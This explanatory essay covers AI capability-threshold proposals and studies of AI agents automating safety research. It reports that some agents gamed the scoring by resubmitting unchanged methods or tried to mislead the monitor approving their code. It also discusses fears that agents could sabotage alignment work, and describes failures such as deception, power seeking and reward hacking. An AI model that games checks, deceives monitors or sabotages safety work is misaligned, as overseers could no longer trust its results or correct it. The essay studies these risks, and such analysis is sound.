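On 30 November Amodei asked for laws that would block companies from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. He also wants mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, and evaluators inside each company with access similar to that of employees. This is close to the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, but it would bind every company, so none would lose ground to a domestic rival by complying.

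OpenAI made its own proposal a few hours later. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman want common standards that limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before a model passed each limit, the company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. For the first limit, it would have to show that people could still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

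OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the *N* pieces of text that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p_N*, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p_N*) / *N*).

A model that gave every correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. Perplexity has advantages as a threshold because it saturates more slowly than an exam and a model has no obvious way to cheat on it.

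But a model's perplexity depends on the text and on how a company's software divides it into pieces. Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that results are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity while using reinforcement learning to make its model much better at finding zero-days. OpenAI has published its models' progress on the measure, but the figures come from its internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

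## What happens when AI systems do the research

If a law held companies at a capability threshold until their safeguards improved, how long they waited would depend on how fast safety researchers could improve them. AI systems now do part of that work, but they also do part of the research that makes models more capable. Whether they speed up safety research or capability research more depends largely on how quickly and reliably someone can tell a good result from a bad one in each.

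### The research loop

In much machine-learning research, a researcher thinks of a change to a model or its training, writes the code, runs the experiment, scores the result, and uses the score to choose the next change. AI agents can now run this whole loop on some problems, and they have improved very fast at the middle steps. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

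How much an agent speeds up the loop depends on the steps it can't shorten. Suppose a researcher takes eight hours to think of a change and code it, and the experiment and the scoring take an hour each. An agent that does the thinking and coding in 15 minutes cuts the loop from 10 hours to 2¼, so it can try more than four times as many ideas in the same time. But if the experiment takes 100 hours and an expert needs another 20 to judge the result, the same agent only cuts the loop from 128 hours to about 120. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has reached this limit because human review of Claude's code has become the bottleneck.

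The score also has to be trustworthy. By Goodhart's law, an agent that tries a hundred methods against a flawed score may well end up exploiting the flaw.

Researchers can score some safety problems quickly and fairly reliably. For example, a program can check whether a model obeyed an instruction hidden in an email. Scalable oversight methods are much harder to score because the supervisors can't easily tell when the system's answers are wrong. Scoring also takes days when a failure appears only after an agent has worked that long, and there are no benchmarks for failures that nobody has noticed.

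Some problems in capability research are slow to solve too. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help more with making a model cheaper to run, which is easy to verify, than with designing a new architecture, which is expensive to test.

### Automated work on ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents carry out the whole research loop for ten safety problems that already had public benchmarks. The study came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

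| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request disguised by an attacker |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says what it privately knows to be false when under pressure |
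| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, the team chose a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the agents tried to fix it.

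1. Four agents surveyed the published methods and wrote a shared summary.
2. Five research agents then worked in parallel. Each read the summary and a leaderboard of results so far, and chose a method.
3. The agent wrote the code and a short paper describing the method, before it had any results.
4. A monitoring model read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or trained the small model to imitate a stronger one.
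5. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it.
6. The result went on the leaderboard and the agent started again, for up to 48 hours.

The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed. If a model started at 0.60 and reached 0.90, the method had closed 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean across them, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%.

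According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier agent that also reduced sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks.

The fixes also worked on tests the agents had never seen. For all ten failures, the leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They did better than the untrained model on almost every failure in Petri, an auditing tool used to provoke bad behaviour in simulated conversations. When agents optimised against only one benchmark, their fix didn't generalise. So researchers who want to automate work on a safety problem need several good tests of it.

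Beating an untrained model is a modest standard, though. A fix that closed 80% of the gap on the known tests and 5% on the hidden one would meet it. The check for lost capability was also lenient. A method failed only if the confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the original model's. On a 500-question test, a model that started at 80% could lose about seven points and still pass. The capability tests covered exam knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, so they would not reveal over-refusal. Chen and colleagues added a check for that in later experiments on larger models.

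### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

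Anthropic doesn't call this a direct comparison, because the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from each result. Choosing the highest score from so many methods also overstates how well the agents did. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 3 points, the highest score would still be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and add that researchers at leading companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and resources.

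The publicity for the study makes the agents' lead over the human researchers look larger than it was. Anthropic says that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. But the 20% is an average over six people's ideas, while the 85% comes from the best method in each of several runs. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

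Even so, the agents were cheap. Running five of them for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960 in model use, excluding GPU costs. One researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction, and the two sets reached similar scores. The starting point seems to matter little when the agents have a good metric to guide the search. People had still made the most important decisions by defining the failures and building the benchmarks.

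A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. In the others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor that approved their code. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

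In another test of the method, on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, and the early version had not yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same Petri audit that produced the score, while Anthropic's own training had to address many problems besides the ten studied.

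The study first appeared in August as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", describes the evidence better.

### How much AI research Claude does

Experts disagree about how much automation will change AI research as a whole. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes a 2025 workshop where some participants expected rapid acceleration and weaker human control, while others expected a mundane extension of existing software tools.

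An index Anthropic published in September 2026 rates the company's own research on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4 Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26% of the work had reached this level in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% had reached at least level 3, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached level 5.

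According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records to build the index and used its own models to make the ratings. Those models may overrate Claude's part, especially if a person's contribution wasn't written down.

The index also measures who does the work, not how fast the work advances. An engineer who hands a quarter of her tasks to Claude and spends the time she saves checking the results may finish no more than before. Anthropic has reported in a system card that it found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Progress could still have sped up a lot, since research that ran 50% faster would fit a year's progress into eight months.

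METR (2026) made a related criticism in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It thought Anthropic's argument overlooked that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. METR also found that a survey of staff about their use of the model provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

### Research without a score

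In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that no program can grade. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

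The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, and produced two complete papers. The authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, many close to the authors' own, but discarded them after small tests on made-up or hand-picked data. A separate AI reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

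Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw many of the same weaknesses. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget and spent all of it in just over two days.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They published the reviews so that others can judge, but for one of the questions they withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper because the original paper is not yet public.

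This study and the one by Chen's team both used Claude Opus 4.8 but had very different results. The model found methods that beat experienced researchers' first ideas when it had a score to improve, but it couldn't tell which ideas deserved a proper test when it didn't have one. Some of the difference may come from the standard each team set, since a paper for a top conference has to do much more than raise a benchmark score.

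### When research speeds itself up

If AI makes AI research faster, better models should help to produce even better ones. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, worked out when this would make progress accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer can reach the same capability with less training compute. The condition is

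*s* + *r* × *c* > 1.

Apart from any help from AI, a 1% rise in efficiency changes the rate of new improvements by *s* per cent. *s* is usually well below 1 because good ideas get harder to find. A 1% rise in efficiency also raises AI capability by *c* per cent, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up new improvements by *r* per cent. The total effect is *s* + *rc* per cent. If *s* is 0.4, *r* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5, the total is 0.8, which is below 1, so progress gradually slows. If *r* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

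Researchers made a rough estimate using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the gain since the launch of coding agents at about 9% per point. That figure relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which are hard to verify, and they say the true value seems to be rising. Progress can still be fast below the 15% threshold, because companies keep adding chips and staff.

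Cunningham and colleagues also explain why an acceleration might stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use one unit of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 2 units to 1.1, and a hundredfold improvement cuts it to 1.01. No improvement can cut the total below 1, because the other process still uses a full unit.

Cunningham and colleagues' model separates "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research. The model doesn't include safety, but safety would fit into it much as the broad capabilities do. An AI system that is better at research can find better safety methods, but making a system safer usually doesn't make it faster at research. Progress in capabilities would then speed up further progress, while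 safety research would gain only as long as someone kept assigning agents to it. The exception is when unsafe agents force a company to stop work, as they did at OpenAI in September, because better safety would have kept the research going.

### Whether automation favours safety

The hopeful argument is that safety research is short of people and AI agents can supply the labour. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, which has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. At $4 an hour, $1 million buys 250,000 hours of an agent's time, or about 125 years of full-time work, which could be a large addition to a field with so few researchers.

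*Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests how this might extend to problems without a good score. Agents would first do experimental work that people can check, including work on better ways to evaluate research. People could then use the better methods to judge less tangible results. If this is right, the time between finding a failure and fixing it should shrink, and problems that are now hard to score should gradually become easier to score.

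But capability teams can buy the same cheap AI labour, and they have more computing power for it to use. In one week in July, safety received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, but a larger share, about 12%, of the part that AI systems drove. These are the only direct figures on the split between safety and capability research, and they cover one week at one company. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power.

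The pessimistic argument is that agents speed up whatever people can check, and capability is easier to check than safety. Chen and colleagues raise this concern about their own method. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. At that rate, five agents working in parallel can finish the training for 150 experiments in 15 hours. If each experiment took three days, they would need 90 days.

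Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research done by AI agents may produce misleading results (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026). They imagine a company that uses each generation of agents to align the next. The agents might sabotage the work, or might honestly fail to find a solution. Bowkis and colleagues worry more that agents who mean no harm will produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The company would then release an unsafe system, believing it was safe.

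A long chain of research makes such errors more likely. If a safety claim depends on 20 results, and each independently has a 2% chance of containing a serious undetected error, there is a 33% chance that at least one does. Having more agents check the work helps much less if they all have the same blind spot. A capability team can make mistakes too, but it usually finds out when the new model performs badly, while a safety team may not find out until the model causes harm.

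If the pessimists are right, scores on benchmarks for known failures should improve quickly while failures that no benchmark measures persist, and people should later find serious errors in automated safety research that had seemed sound.

Both sides would have predicted the success that Chen and colleagues report, since all ten failures had benchmarks. It shows that agents can do useful safety research, but it can't settle the disagreement about automation. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues comes closer to testing it. Agents worked on two questions close to problems on safety agendas: how to control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when data no longer resemble the training data. They made little progress on either. But the original authors saw at once that the agents' papers were bad, so these were not the convincing errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear.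 Agents this weak at open-ended work would also hold back any capability research that needs it, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much capability research does.

No study has given the same agents matched safety and capability problems and measured how far they got on each. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. If companies reported that share separately for safety and capability, along with the hours people spent checking the results, outsiders could see which was gaining more from AI. Anthropic could probably start with the internal records it used for its index.
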